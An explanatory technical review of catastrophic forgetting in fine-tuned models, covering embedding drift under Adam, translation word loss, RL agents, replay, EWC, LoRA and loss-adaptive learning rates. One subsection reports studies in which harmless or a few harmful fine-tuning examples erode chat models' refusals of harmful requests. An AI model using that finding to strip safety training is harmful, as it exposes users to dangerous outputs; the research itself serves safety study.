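Even when the training sets were small, Guo and colleagues used large validation sets to choose the strength of the penalty from 20 values. These held 15% of the patients, or about 5,700 at SickKids and 6,600 in MIMIC-IV. A model "trained on two patients" therefore relied on thousands of other labelled patients to set its penalty. Guo and colleagues assume that hospitals will have such data for evaluation and acknowledge that this may affect the results. A hospital with only 128 labels must fix the penalty in advance or set aside some of the 128 for validation.

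### Distorted features

Training the whole network at once can also worsen its performance on inputs missing from the small sample. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the first training steps, which adjust the older layers to suit a new output layer whose weights are still arbitrary.

A tiny network shows the effect. It has one feature, h, which should equal 1 when any program has a file open:

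h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and score = v × h

x₁ is 1 when a backup program has the file open, and x₂ is 1 when an editor does. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so h is right for both. The correct score is 2 in either case, so the ideal output weight is v = 2. But v starts at 0.5, and all the new examples come from the backup program.

| What the engineers train | v | b₁ | b₂ | Score for backup | Score for editor |
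|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| v first, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, small training steps increase v and b₁ together until their product is 2. No example involves the editor, so b₂ stays at 1 and no longer matches the new v. In the second row, v reaches 2 on its own. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing.

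Kumar and colleagues tested this with image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. On data like the fine-tuning examples, training all the layers was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the output layer, but on shifted data it was 7 points less accurate. Training the output layer first and then all the layers was more accurate than training all the layers from the start, by 1 point on data like the fine-tuning examples and 10 points on shifted data. This two-stage method relies on good pretrained features. If h lacks what the new environment requires, the second stage still has to change it using the available examples.

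Tomihari and Sato (2024) later studied the two-stage method in language models, in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They found a second reason it works. The first stage makes the output weights larger, which reduces how much the features change in the second stage. Larger output weights can also make the model's probabilities less accurate. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant corrects this, but the engineers need labelled examples outside the training set to choose the constant.

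## What catastrophic forgetting removes and where it occurs

In the first section, a short round of training on the second computer's log raised the file model's loss on the first computer's log by 0.462 nats. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on new data makes a model much worse on old data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums that each included a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on 17 sums that each included a 2. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got much worse at first. In another experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when it trained on both together, but forgot the first list when it trained on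 them one after the other. Roger Ratcliff found similar forgetting in 1990, and making the networks larger did not prevent it.

The old and new tasks share the same weights, but the loss during the second stage measures only the new task. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) provide. The new task requires 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because x₂ is 0, so the old input now gives 4. The weights (3, −1) would be right for both tasks, but without the old example in the loss, training doesn't change w₂. This network therefore had the capacity to keep the old task, unlike the file model, which can't tell the two computers apart from one event.

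### How an absent token loses probability

Han and colleagues show how this happens in the output embeddings of a language model. The loss for one prediction, where y is the token that came next, is

L = −ln p(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the vocabulary.

The derivative of the second term with respect to a token's score z(t) is p(t), and the first term subtracts 1 if t is the correct token. Since z(t) = h · w(t), the gradient for the token's output embedding is

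∂L/∂w(t) = (p(t) − 1) h if t = y, and p(t) h otherwise.

Gradient descent moves the correct token's embedding towards the context vector h, which raises the token's score, and moves every other token's embedding away from h. The embedding of a token that occurs regularly moves in both directions, but a token that never occurs in the new data is never correct, so every prediction moves its embedding away from h and lowers its score.

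If the second computer's software never logs a `close`, each training step slightly lowers the score of `close` and no step raises it. The score also falls in the first computer's contexts, because context vectors have a lot in common. When Han and colleagues trained three models on Korean text, 66 to 81% of the movement in the output embeddings of tokens absent from the text (measured by squared distance) was along a single direction, compared with 3 to 13% for tokens that were common in it.

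Input embeddings are mostly unaffected by this, because training changes an embedding only when its token occurs. In five models with separate input and output embeddings, 35 to 51% of the numbers in the input table never received a gradient during the Korean training, whereas every number in the output table received one.

These pushes would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, because p(t) is tiny for most absent tokens. But engineers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight:

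step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at 0.00001, both m and √v are 0.00001. With the default ε of 0.00000001, the step is

η × 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.00000001) = 0.999η

Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would have moved the weight by 0.00001η, about 100,000 times less. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts Adam's step to 0.091η. The table gives the step as a fraction of η for three steady gradients.

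| Gradient | ε = 0.00000001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.00001, typical of the network's body | 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.00000005, typical of an output embedding | 0.833 | 0.0005 |

The gradient also has to keep the same sign, because alternating signs cancel out in m but not in v, which keeps the steps small. The gradient always pushes absent tokens in the same direction. Over 120 training steps, the net displacement of the weights with the smallest gradients was 67 to 90% of the total distance they travelled. It was 25 to 43% for the weights with the largest gradients, which changed direction more often.

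### Freezing one part at a time

To test whether this drift causes forgetting, Han and colleagues repeated the Korean training with different groups of weights frozen at their original values. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it. The table shows how much forgetting they prevented by freezing the same number of weights in each part of the network, choosing those with the smallest gradients.

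| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | (shared with output) | 12.3% |

Freezing the output embeddings did not reduce learning in any of the five models. A sixth, Pythia-160M, forgot 3.1 nats at the learning rate at which it learned most, and no way of freezing the output embeddings helped. At a lower rate, it behaved like the other five.

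The paper's subtitle places catastrophic forgetting in the output embeddings of absent tokens, but this is a stronger claim than these results support. In four of the five models, freezing a group of body weights with larger gradients prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did, although that group contained many more weights. In TinyLlama, for example, freezing the group prevented 57.0% of the forgetting but also reduced learning by 13.5%. In Pythia-410M, it reduced learning by 40.7%. A large part of the forgetting therefore happens in body weights that also hold what the model is learning, whereas the model can learn without changing the output embeddings of absent tokens.

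### Predicting forgetting from token counts

If forgetting most affects tokens that are absent from the new training data, counting tokens before training should give some warning. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the source text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new training data. For example, if the first computer's log repeats open, read, close and the second computer never logs a close, the deficiency is one third.

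| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Computer code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats | 0.083 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats | 0.512 nats |

The order was also correct for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The sizes of the gaps are less informative, because Han and colleagues trained on each text at the learning rate that taught the model most about it. For Pythia, this was 0.0001 for Korean and 0.00003 for the other two texts. When they trained Pythia-410M on code at 0.0001, it forgot 0.325 nats. Korean therefore caused about twice as much forgetting as code at the same learning rate, compared with eight times as much when the rates differed.

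Three kinds of text are also too few to establish a general rule. Across ten combinations of model and text, the rank correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that Han and colleagues had set in advance. Engineers can use the count to help decide which of two logs is riskier for a particular model, but not to predict how many nats the model will lose.

### Slowing the output embeddings

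As the calculation suggests, raising ε slows the drift of absent tokens. Han and colleagues raised it to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone, which leaves the steps in the rest of the network unchanged. In seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting caused by training on Korean, without reducing average learning over about three runs per model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, forgetting fell from 0.629 to 0.202 nats.

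Freezing the output embeddings of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times gave nearly the same result on Qwen, as did updating an embedding only when its token was in the current batch. At the same learning rate, the three methods removed 69.5%, 70.7% and 70.2% of the forgetting. The methods have little in common except that they limit the drift, so their agreement is good evidence that the drift itself causes forgetting.

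The improvement also shows up in what the model can do. Pythia-6.9B averaged 65.9% on five language tests before training on mathematics and 62.7% afterwards. With a higher ε, it kept 65.4%. (This experiment used a smaller increase in ε and mixed in 1% of old data.)

Raising ε doesn't always reduce forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M six times instead of three, in two of the runs the model retained little more of its old knowledge and learned less Korean. At the highest learning rates, ordinary training breaks down, and raising ε did not fix this for the smaller Pythia models. The method applies only to optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient as Adam does.

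LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen, which accounts for much of its protection against forgetting. Qwen2.5-0.5B forgot 0.121 nats with LoRA, but 2.820 nats, 23 times as much, when Han and colleagues also trained the output embeddings. Raising ε for those embeddings reduced this to 0.252. Qwen uses one table for input and output embeddings, so unfreezing the output also separated the two. TinyLlama, which already has separate tables, still forgot 16 times as much when its output embeddings were unfrozen.

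The low-rank restriction also helps limit forgetting. LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of ordinary training, and at that rate TinyLlama without LoRA forgot 5.13 nats even with its output embeddings frozen. Unfreezing the whole output table just to train a row for the token "fetch" would also let the rows for all tokens absent from the fine-tuning data drift, which embedding tuning avoids.

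The drift is hard to reverse. Han and colleagues tried subtracting the shared direction from the absent tokens' embeddings, which recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Removing the rest of the movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. They conclude that this remainder had been compensating for the drift, so editing only one part upsets the balance between them. Moving every weight halfway back to its original value undid 81% of Qwen's forgetting, but also 29.9% of the learning.

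The pattern changes when the new data uses familiar words. Han and colleagues compared Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, with KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. Raising ε for the output embeddings removed 29.8 to 43.3% of the forgetting with KoAlpaca but only 5.6 to 14.6% with Alpaca. Raising it in the body removed about a third of the forgetting with Alpaca in both models they tested. Qwen still learned almost as much from the new data, but Pythia-1.4B learned 6.7% less. So if a software update only reorders familiar log events, slowing learning in the output embeddings will probably help little.

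### Words that translation models lose

A rise in loss doesn't show what a user would notice. Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, looked at which words translation models stopped using. They adapted a German-to-English model to five subjects and an English-to-Japanese model to three. They deliberately trained the models long enough to cause forgetting, then tested them on general news.

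One study measured forgetting by counting, in each sentence, the tokens that the original model had translated correctly and the adapted model had not. For example, if "billion" appears twice in both the reference translation and the original model's output, but only once in the adapted model's output, the count is one. The share forgotten is the total count divided by the number of tokens in the reference translations. It was 7% after training on legal texts and 25% after training on the Koran.

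Some replacements were harmless, such as "match" for "game", but others changed the meaning. After training on medical texts, which contained "million" 464 times and never "billion", the model sometimes wrote "million" where it had correctly written "billion" before. After training on the Koran, it sometimes wrote "month" instead of "week". It also replaced "England" with "United Kingdom" in 10 of 14 places. The training text never contains that phrase, but it contains the two words separately, which seems to have been enough to cause the replacement.

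These examples fit the account that models tend to forget tokens absent from the new data. For every subject, the adapted model forgot tokens missing from the new data more often than tokens present in it. The rates were 60% for missing tokens and 17% for present ones with the Koran, and 47% and 9% with the medical texts. But the model adapted to the Koran still used "genes", which is also missing from that data. Saunders and DeNeefe point out that the closest word in the data, "species", was not a plausible replacement.

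A token absent from the new data is most at risk when that data contains something that could take its place, because the softmax makes a token's probability depend on how far its score is above or below its rivals' scores. Suppose "England" has a score of 10 and its only serious rival has 8, so "England" has a probability of 0.88. If training lowers its score by 3, its probability falls to 0.27 and the rival becomes more likely. If the rival's score had been 4, the same drop would have lowered the probability only from nearly 1 to 0.95.

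Across the eight subjects, the drop in translation quality was closely related to vocabulary coverage, the share of the general vocabulary that appears in the new data, but not significantly related to the number of sentence pairs. When Saunders and DeNeefe cut the other German-to-English datasets to roughly the size of the Koran dataset, forgetting increased, but the Koran dataset still caused by far the most.

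They also tested coverage more directly by adding general sentences that contained missing tokens. With about 19,600 such sentences among 248,000 medical ones, the loss on general news fell from 8.3 to 1.7 BLEU points. The model again translated "billion" correctly wherever the original model had. The added sentences were also a small form of replay, so they may have preserved more than the missing words.

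### Skills that agents stop practising

In the examples so far, forgetting harms only the source environment, which might not matter to engineers who have left it for good. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, show that it can also harm performance in the target environment. They studied agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Such an agent trains on the situations it reaches, which at first are only the early ones. By the time it gets further, it may have forgotten the skills it needs there.

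One agent had learned to play the second part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game made up of connected rooms, starting from Room 7. Wołczyk and colleagues then trained it on the whole game from the first room. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7, and by then its success rate there had fallen sharply. Further practice raised the success rate but did not restore it to its original level.

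In a robotics test, an agent could already do the last two of four tasks and had to learn the first two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the last task was zero, even though it still gave a high probability to some of the right movements. One wrong action can make a whole sequence fail, so partial forgetting was enough to make the agent fail the task.

*NetHack* is a more complicated case because the agent started with some skill at every stage. It had learned the game by imitating a rule-based program, but it made so many mistakes that it rarely left the first level, and it scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, but fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from its original choices raised its score to over 10,000.

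Applying that penalty only in situations the agent was currently reaching helped on the fourth level but did not reliably preserve the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the game. Applying it to stored situations from the rule-based program's games preserved that skill too. The agent lost skills it did not practise, even though the game had not changed.

Something similar could happen to a log detector. Suppose the first computer ran a large backup at the end of each month and the second one does too. Fine-tuning on the second computer's first week of logs may make the model worse at handling backups just before one occurs. Here the gap comes from the order of the data rather than from an agent's choices.

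### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that later fine-tuning could undo some of this training even when the new data was harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, and both models became more willing to carry out harmful instructions. Training on harmful examples had a larger effect, and ten such examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with it.

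Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on Alpaca and measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
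| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The results for training all the weights probably overstate the damage a careful engineer would see. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the training had damaged much more than its refusals. Qwen's results are clearer because after 100 examples its MMLU score had fallen by less than 5 points, yet it gave unsafe answers to most harmful requests.

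The larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the training data. In three LoRA runs per dataset on each of seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics problems weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B.

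Cao and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. They fitted a logistic regression, called a probe, to the original model's internal vectors at the last token of each request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

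A second probe read the vector at the last position before the answer begins, and its results tracked the changes in refusals. The distance between harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group, was typically 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless ones.

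So these models have not forgotten which requests are harmful, at least as far as a probe can measure. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may have differed in style. On requests from other collections, the first probe kept 84% of its original separation in versions with weakened refusals, and the second kept 46%. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Neither study tested models above 32 billion parameters.

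Guo and colleagues conclude that the change is in the last layers. They replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer output at the start of the answer with the original model's, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the first word. Copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the change had begun.

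### Erased or only out of reach

If fine-tuning erases a skill, the model has to learn it again from the beginning. If the skill is still there but unused, a few examples should bring it back. We can tell these cases apart by testing whether the model learns the skill faster than one that never had it.

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, trained image classifiers on up to 20 tasks in a row, such as telling apart five kinds of object, without showing them the earlier tasks again. Accuracy on the old tasks often fell close to chance, but it recovered to nearly its previous best after adaptation with five examples. The same number of examples helped much less on tasks the network had not yet learned, so the quick recovery came from earlier training and not just from the tasks being easy. This suggests that the usual test, which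 gives the network no examples of the old task, overstates how much the network has forgotten.

The refusals also came back quickly. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama that had received extra safety training.

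This recovery alone is less convincing than the result for images, because a model that refused every request would also give 0% unsafe answers, and a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. But together with the probe results from Cao and colleagues, it makes it unlikely that erasure explains most of the lost refusals.

The forgetting in the game and robot agents is harder to explain as a loss of access. They relearned slowly, and the robot learned a different way to do the job, giving its original movements a lower probability than before. Wołczyk and colleagues also found that the network's internal vectors changed early in fine-tuning and did not change back. The difference may be due to the length of training, since these agents trained for hundreds of thousands or millions of steps without encountering the old situations, whereas Cao and colleagues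 fine-tuned for only 200 steps. This is a guess, because the tasks also differ in many other ways.

Han and colleagues' failed repairs don't settle the question for language models either. The repairs edited the weights without any source data, and a few examples might still restore knowledge that no simple edit can.

Engineers could run the test on the file model with a few hundred lines from the first computer. They would train a copy of the adapted model and a new network on those lines, then compare how quickly the loss falls in each. But even a fast recovery wouldn't help if one detector has to monitor both computers at once, because retraining it on the first could make it forget the second.

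## Training methods that limit forgetting

A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a low forgetting score means little unless the model has also learned the new task. Methods are comparable only when they start from the same model, train on the same data and learn roughly the same amount.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a comparison in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three subjects the models had little knowledge of: invented authors, undergraduate chemistry and Galician, a language rare in training data. In each cell below, the first number is the score on the new task and the second is the average change on four general tests, in percentage points. For Galician, the score comes from comparisons with the original model's answers, and 50 means no difference.

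| New task, model | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Small fixed steps | Weight penalty | LoRA | Loss-adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen | 53.5 | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 83.5, −5.4 | 82.3, −7.4 | 83.3, +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama | 52.8 | 83.3, −9.0 | 69.5, −1.4 | 82.8, −6.4 | 82.0, −5.3 | 84.3, −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen | 29.2 | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 57.5, −11.0 | 51.7, −2.1 | 65.0, −1.6 |
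| Chemistry, Llama | 38.3 | 55.8, −9.6 | 51.7, −0.1 | 60.8, −9.3 | 53.3, −2.1 | 56.7, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen | 50.0 | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 92.0, −18.6 | 90.5, −13.4 | 90.0, −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama | 50.0 | 97.0, −8.5 | 94.0, −1.8 | 97.0, −8.7 | 97.0, −6.1 | 98.5, −0.5 |

Qwen gained only 12 points with small fixed steps, compared with 30 with standard fine-tuning, although the method looks safe in the first row. Another method in the same test skips tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. It raised Qwen's general scores by 0.6 points, but the author score rose only from 53.5 to 53.8 because the skipped tokens contained the new facts.

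### Replay

Replay mixes source data into the new training data. At each step, the loss has two parts:

total loss = L(new examples) + λ L(source examples)

The weight λ, or the share of source examples in each batch, sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Suppose fetch follows every open on the second computer, while read follows 70% of opens on the first. If one in ten opens in the training mix comes from the first computer, the file model's best prediction gives read a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 after an open, because the model sees only the previous event. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same rule for a simplified model, showing that if a share λ of the data is old, the best solution retains a share λ of the old behaviour.

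By that rule, preserving most of the old behaviour would take mostly old data. But the rule assumes that making the new behaviour more probable makes the old behaviour less probable. A model with a longer memory can distinguish the two computers, so a small share of old data may be enough. This is probably why Saunders and DeNeefe prevented most of the loss in translation quality by adding general sentences to their medical texts, even though these sentences made up less than a tenth of the total.

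Often the source data is unavailable, because a hospital can't share its records or a developer hasn't published its training text. Pseudo-rehearsal instead uses data generated by the old model. The engineers could generate a log from the file model's table, choosing read after an open 70% of the time, write 20% of the time, and so on. This works perfectly for a model that is only a table. Data generated by a larger model repeats the model's mistakes and seldom includes rare sequences such as a month-end backup. Prashant and colleagues add that generating and filtering such data takes extra work.

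If the engineers still have suitable inputs, the old model can label them instead. Each label gives a probability for every possible next event, so one labelled *open* provides information that would take many *opens* to gather from a real log. But if all the inputs come from the second computer, the old model puts most of the probability after an *open* on *read*, while the next event in the log is *fetch*. The two parts of the loss then conflict, which slows learning. Penalising the KL divergence from the original model's predictions has the same effect.

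*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines such a penalty with approximate replay, in which similar text stands in for the original training data. The experiments covered four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With a weak penalty (a weight of 0.001), the models learned as much as with standard LoRA and forgot less than a seventh as much. With a penalty ten times as strong, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less. With the weak penalty but no replay, they still forgot considerably, so the replayed text accounted for much of the reduction in forgetting.

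### Choosing when to replay

Simple replay rehearses old examples at fixed intervals. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, instead estimate how well the model remembers each stored example. An example's memory strength m is 1 just after rehearsal and then decays at each step:

m_next = m × exp(−(α + γ φ(loss)) / S)

- α is the basic rate of decay.
- φ(loss) is larger for examples on which the model currently has a high loss, and γ sets how much this matters.
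- S is the example's stability, which grows with each rehearsal and slows the decay.

The method chooses an example for replay with probability proportional to m^(−ζ), where a larger ζ favours weak memories more strongly. With ζ = 1, an example with m = 0.25 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with m = 0.5. The gaps between rehearsals also grow, for example from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15, and the share of old data falls towards a minimum. Lu and colleagues took the idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory but treat it only as a heuristic.

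The models were fine-tuned on 11 tasks in a row, then tested on all 11. The table shows accuracy on the first task (classifying news) and the last (a set of mathematics problems).

| Model, task | No replay | Fixed replay | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first task | 62.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last task | 37.6% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first task | 78.1% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
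| Llama-3.1-8B, last task | 30.2% | 32.9% | 36.3% |

No training followed the last task, so its scores measure learning rather than forgetting. By that measure, replay did not reduce learning here. For Qwen, most of the gain on the first task came from replay itself, and the adaptive schedule added 1.7 points. Llama forgot little of that task even without replay.

MSSR took 5% longer to train than fixed replay. In a separate test of the intervals, average accuracy was 76.1% with a constant gap of 3, 77.8% with gaps of 1, 3, 7 and 15, and 78.5% with MSSR's sequence. Growing gaps seem to help, but the 0.7-point difference between the two growing sequences is too small to favour either one without a measure of variation between runs.

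### Replay against returning attacks

Forgetting is a security problem when an attacker can return to an old method after the detector has adapted to a new one. Knapińska and Furdek (2026) studied this on a laboratory optical network in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*. Attackers can disrupt such a network by injecting a jamming signal or squeezing the fibre to disturb the light's polarisation. The detector is a small neural network with 100 hidden units, not a sequence model. It classifies each minute's measurements, such as signal power and error rate, as normal or an attack.

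The network trains on each batch of 100 samples after classifying them. If its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on normal samples) falls below 90%, the system replaces some of the normal samples in the batch with stored samples of the current attack, until attacks make up half the batch. When an attack returned, the network recovered its accuracy an average of 13.5 batches sooner (about 22 hours at one sample a minute) than when it trained on unmodified batches.

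Adding a second layer to the network was a competitive alternative. The deeper network reached a balanced accuracy of 95% about 13 batches sooner than replay did, although replay was slightly faster to reach the median accuracy. Using both cut the time to reach 95% by 37% compared with the deeper network alone. (The paper's abstract credits this reduction to replay alone.)

The system replays old attacks only after accuracy has dropped, so it speeds up relearning but doesn't prevent the first misses. It also relies on operators to label missed attacks afterwards. Each attack period in the test needed about 2,600 attack samples, but the researchers had recorded only 1,440 of each type, so some samples must have appeared more than once. This made the test fairly easy, because a stored sample could be an exact copy of a later one, while a real attack would never repeat its measurements exactly.

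### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need source data during the new training. It discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task:

total loss = L(new examples) + (λ / 2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)², with the sum running over the weights k.

- θ_k is the current value of a weight, and θ*_k is its value before the new training.
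- F_k is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information. It is the average, over the source data, of the squared derivative of ln p(y) with respect to that weight.
- λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

Suppose a model has two weights with importances of 9 and 1, and the new task requires their sum to rise by 0.2. Ordinary training might raise each by 0.1, which would increase the old task's loss by an estimated ½ (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.050 nats. The solution that minimizes the penalty raises the important weight by 0.02 and the other by 0.18. The estimated increase is then ½ (9 × 0.02² + 1 × 0.18²) = 0.018 nats, and the model learns the new task equally well.

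The formula penalises changes to each weight separately, so it can give the wrong solution a lower penalty. The small network in the previous section started with weights (1, 1). Training moved them to (3, 1), which spoiled the old task, although (3, −1) would have been right for both tasks. With λ = 1 and both importances equal to 1, the penalty for moving to (3, −1) is ½ (2² + 2²) = 4, even though nothing is forgotten, while the penalty for moving to (3, 1) is only 2.

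Storing an importance value for every pair of weights would fix this, but a model with 4 billion weights would need 16 quintillion values. Even the simpler version has to store an importance and an original value for each weight, and computing the importances takes extra gradient calculations on source data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is hard to scale when training runs across many machines. The paper's own method protects the weights that moved furthest during training on earlier tasks, on the theory that important weights tend to receive larger updates. This adds almost no overhead, but it protects no weights during the first task, so it would not help a pretrained model that engineers adapt only once.

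The penalty in Prashant and colleagues' test is simpler than EWC because it treats all weights as equally important. On the author questions it reduced Qwen's forgetting from 9.6 to 5.4 points with no loss of learning, but on Galician it increased forgetting from 14.3 to 18.6. Summed over all six rows, forgetting was 59.4 points, compared with 61.9 for standard fine-tuning. The researchers used the same penalty strength throughout, and a stronger one might have reduced forgetting more. The results are therefore evidence against an untuned, unweighted penalty, but they don't test EWC.

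### What LoRA protects

Dan Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA's low-rank restriction limits both how much a model forgets and how much it learns during fine-tuning.

Prashant and colleagues' results partly confirm this. Qwen's chemistry score rose by 22.5 points with LoRA and 33.3 with standard fine-tuning, while forgetting was 2.1 points with LoRA and 10.9 with standard fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage was much smaller where it learned about as much as standard fine-tuning. On the authors and Galician, its scores were within 1.5 points of standard fine-tuning's, and its total forgetting over those four comparisons was 32.2 points, compared with 41.4, a reduction of 22%.

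Llama's chemistry result is more favourable to LoRA. LoRA reduced forgetting from 9.6 points to 2.1, and the chemistry score was only 2.5 points lower. All the chemistry scores are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the test had 120 questions, so 2.5 points would be a difference of three questions.

The researchers chose each method's training settings by its score on the new task, regardless of forgetting, and the lowest LoRA learning rate they tried was 0.0002. LoRA might have caused less forgetting with gentler settings, but *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* also found severe forgetting with standard LoRA. LoRA saves memory, and keeping the output embeddings frozen helps reduce forgetting, but LoRA alone isn't a reliable way to preserve old skills.

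### Smaller steps when the loss is high

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but it usually reduces learning too. Prashant and colleagues lower it only while the loss on the new data is high. Their argument starts from plain gradient descent, where each step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the network's derivatives are bounded, the log-probability of any old token can change by at most a constant times the length of that step, plus a smaller second-order term.

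The gradient is in turn limited by the loss. It depends on the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities, and a result called Pinsker's inequality shows that this gap is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. Together these give

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. Setting η = κ / √L, for a chosen constant κ, keeps the first term the same at every step. In the file example, the loss on the new log fell from 3.376 to 0.707 nats, so the learning rate would rise by a factor of about 2.2 during training. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate at 0.00005.

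The bound is only a worst case, and it applies to plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient (see the previous section), so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean smaller steps. Consistent with this, one of the paper's tests found that limiting the gradient's length to 0.01 instead of 1 reduced Qwen's forgetting on the author task only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. The theory therefore motivates the method better than it explains why the method works.

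The loss-adaptive schedule matched or beat standard fine-tuning on the new task in five of the six rows and was 0.2 points behind in the other. Total forgetting fell from 61.9 to 3.9 points. The 3.9 is the 5.7 points lost in four rows minus small gains in the other two.

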